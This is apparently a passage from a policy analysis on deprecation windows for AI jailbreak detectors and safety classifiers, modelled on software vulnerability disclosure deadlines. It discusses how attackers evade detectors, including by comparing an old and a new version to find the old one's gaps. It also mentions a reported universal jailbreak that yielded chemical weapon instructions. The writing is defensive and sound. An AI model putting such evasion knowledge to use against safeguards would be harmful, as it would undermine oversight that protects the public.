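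The safety case depends on changing the safeguards quickly. The hypothetical developer retrains its models on new jailbreaks every 24 hours and can restrict access if that fails. Freezing a detector and guaranteeing six months' notice before withdrawing it would break both assumptions. A provider relying on this argument must therefore be able to repair or withdraw every version in service within the month.

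The developer also has to keep testing after release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends a continuous signal of risk, for example from a permanent bounty programme. Clymer and colleagues add that the red team should look for jailbreaks on sale, and the developer should buy any that a novice could afford. A falling price would be an early sign that λ is rising.

Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when. This looks especially doubtful for a version about to be retired, because a public jailbreak and a published shutdown date would both give people a reason to act soon.

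### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Security researchers have long had to decide how many days a known weakness can safely stay open. When they report a flaw, they usually give the vendor a deadline to fix it before they publish. Two researchers shortened their deadline in November 2026.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced the change at Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws. Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later.

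| Organisation | Earlier deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus up to 30 for users to install the fix | 90 days in total; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest |

Both give the same reason, which is that AI has made flaws easier to find, so a second person is more likely to discover one while the vendor is still working on it. Older evidence suggested that such rediscovery was rare. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a RAND study of secret software exploits in which the risk of one becoming public was under 1% in the first 90 days, and the average exploit lasted 6.9 years. The study's sample was small and possibly unusual, and it measured when exploits became public rather than when other attackers found them. Anthropic says it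 now sees more rediscovery but gives no rate, so the new deadlines are informed judgements rather than calculations.

Disclosure deadlines are also an imperfect precedent. They start when someone reports a flaw and are meant to put pressure on the vendor, whereas the provider chooses when a deprecation window starts, often with no particular flaw in mind. But both depend on how long a weakness is likely to stay private, and a provider that set a six-month window several years ago should ask whether its reasons still hold. In the exposure model, cutting the service life to a third makes sense if discoveries have become roughly nine times as frequent.

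Silvanovich also explains that Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days for installing a fix because attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix so quickly that it is reasonable to assume no delay. Something similar can happen when a provider improves a detector and keeps the old version available. Anyone with access to both can look for material that only the new one flags, which points to the old one's weaknesses. If the new version fixes a serious weakness, the old one needs a much shorter window than it would after a routine update.

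Project Zero is lowering its deadline in steps because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. Vendors also feared that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. A detector provider could also shorten its deprecation window in steps, from 180 days to 90 and then to 60, and publish the dates in advance so that customers can automate their tests.

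The two organisations disagree about severity. Anthropic allows less time for the worst flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Both points hold in the exposure model, where severity affects h and the likelihood of discovery affects λ. A larger h shortens a detector's best service life even if λ stays the same. A provider should therefore set shorter windows for detectors that guard against worse harms, without assuming that attackers will overlook weaknesses in other detectors.

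### Emergency retirement

A weakness that attackers are already using needs a separate deadline. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* cut its deadline from 90 days to seven when there was evidence of attacks on real users, and Anthropic also keeps a seven-day limit for such cases. A detector provider could likewise commit to repairing the affected version, moving customers to another, or shutting it down within seven days of confirming that attackers are using a serious evasion. OpenAI's policy already allows shorter notice for safety reasons, but customers could prepare better if they knew how short it might be.

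For less serious evasions, the provider can compare the harm from waiting with the cost of rushing. If a version has R days left and can't be repaired, early withdrawal makes sense when

hR > extra cost of withdrawing it now

Suppose withdrawing the version early would do 20h of extra harm, where h is the daily harm from the evasion. With 120 days left, the provider should withdraw it. With 15 days left, the provider should normally let the window run, unless the evasion is spreading or the harm is getting worse. If a repair would take 14 days, the provider should compare the 20h with the 14h of harm done before the repair is ready, and withdrawal would not be worthwhile even with 120 days left.

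A provider can respond to an evasion faster if it has prepared. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) lists the stages that slow down software fixes: checking the report, writing the fix, testing it, waiting for any partner companies to approve it, delivering it, and sometimes restarting the system. A hosted detector avoids most of the later delays because customers install nothing. Its provider spends the time confirming the evasion, training a classifier and checking it for false alarms. Silvanovich advises vendors to work out how they would handle an urgent flaw before one arrives. For a detector, that means keeping a tested fallback version ready and practising the switch to it.

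The provider also has to hear about the evasion. In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to accept reports all year round, under a limited embargo, and an independent body to publish how long each fix takes. Customers could use those repair times to judge whether their provider is likely to repair an evasion within 14 days.

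### Replay tests before a shutdown

Before a provider announces a shutdown, it should test known evasions against the new version. If most still work, forcing customers to move would cost them K and stop few attackers. The provider should then improve the new version first, unless the old one has another serious fault.

When someone finds an evasion for the newest version, the provider should also test it on every older version still in service, because fixing the newest version doesn't fix the others. The provider should test the emergency fallback version too. If it reverts to last year's detector without testing it against last year's evasions, it may remove one vulnerability and reintroduce several.

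### Choosing a length

The right window depends mainly on who chooses the version, what access attackers have, and how much harm an evasion does. The lengths below are judgements guided by the model, and a provider with its own data on attacks and customers should adjust them.

| Who chooses the version | Attackers' access | Harm from an evasion | Deprecation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Public queries | Severe | None |
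| The attacker | Public queries | Moderate | Up to 14 days |
| The customer | Public queries | Severe | 14 to 30 days |
| The customer | Public queries | Moderate | 30 to 90 days |
| The customer | Only through customers' own sites | Moderate | 90 to 180 days |
| Either | A copy of the detector | Any | As long as a safe rollout takes, usually days |

A developer can retire an old detector with no deprecation window and still give users notice before withdrawing the old language model, because it can put its newest external classifier in front of that model. If the developer won't also retrain its probes for the old model, it should retire the model sooner.

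Where customers choose the version, the provider can reduce the risk of a deprecation window by closing the old version to new accounts on the day it announces the deprecation. Existing customers can still compare the two versions, but an attacker can no longer sign up to practise on the old one. An attacker who already has an account can still practise on it, which is one reason to lower the query limits of customers who hardly use the service.

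When attackers have a copy of a detector version, the provider should keep its deprecation window short so that customers stop relying on it, but should still release the replacement in stages.

A provider can give long notice and still limit total exposure by publishing the shutdown date on the day of release. In the example, a version with a fixed life of 180 days gives its first customers 180 days' notice and has about 61 evaded days. A version that serves for a year before the same 180 days' notice begins has about 358 evaded days. Customers who adopt the fixed-life version late get less notice, so its successor should be ready at least 30 days before the shutdown, or earlier for customers whose own rules require more testing.
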